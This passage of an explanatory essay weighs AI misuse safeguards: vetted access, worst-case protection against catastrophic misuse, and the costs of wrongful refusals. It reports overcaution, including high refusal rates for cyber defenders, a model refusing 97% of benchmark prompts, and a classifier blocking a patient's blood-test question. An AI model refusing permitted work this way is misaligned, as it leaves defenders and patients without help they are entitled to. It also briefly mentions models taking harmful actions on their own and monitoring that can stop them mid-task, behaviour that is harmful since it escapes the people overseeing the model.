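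Vetting reduces the number of possible misusers, but not necessarily their share of users. Suppose that ten of an assistant's million users would misuse it. All ten apply for vetted access, along with 10,000 security workers, and the check rejects nine of the misusers and none of the workers. The share of misusers has then risen from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10,000. But their number has fallen from ten to one, and the number matters more when a single person could cause a disaster.

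Vetted access also disadvantages people who never get it. A large bank can prove what it does more easily than a student or a volunteer who maintains free software. Vetting also doesn't prevent harmful actions that the model takes on its own. OpenAI treats these as a separate risk and uses monitoring that can stop the model during a task.

### When one success is enough

The argument for worst-case protection is strongest where one harmful answer could contribute to a catastrophe. OpenAI's "Critical" level covers models that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of harmful requests still lets through 1 in every 1,000, and people who intend harm look for requests that will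 get through. By comparison, a wrongful refusal usually wastes someone's time or leaves them with a worse answer.

Critics reply that these smaller losses add up, and that some of them reduce safety. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. If a defender cannot get help finding a flaw, the flaw stays open to attackers. Users can also leave, much as pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering. Joseph Perla, who runs a company that directs requests to different models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). In *RefusalBench*, Opus 4.7 refused 97% of the prompts overall, while Mistral Large 3 refused less than 1% of the same prompts. A refusal also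 prevents less harm if a comparably capable model answers the same question.

The argument against refusing everyone is stronger for cybersecurity than for biological weapons. Defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge about software flaws, so refusing everyone leaves real systems unprotected. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for instructions to make a biological weapon, so strictly refusing to give them does the public very little harm. The harm grows when the classifier also blocks a patient who wants to understand a blood test.
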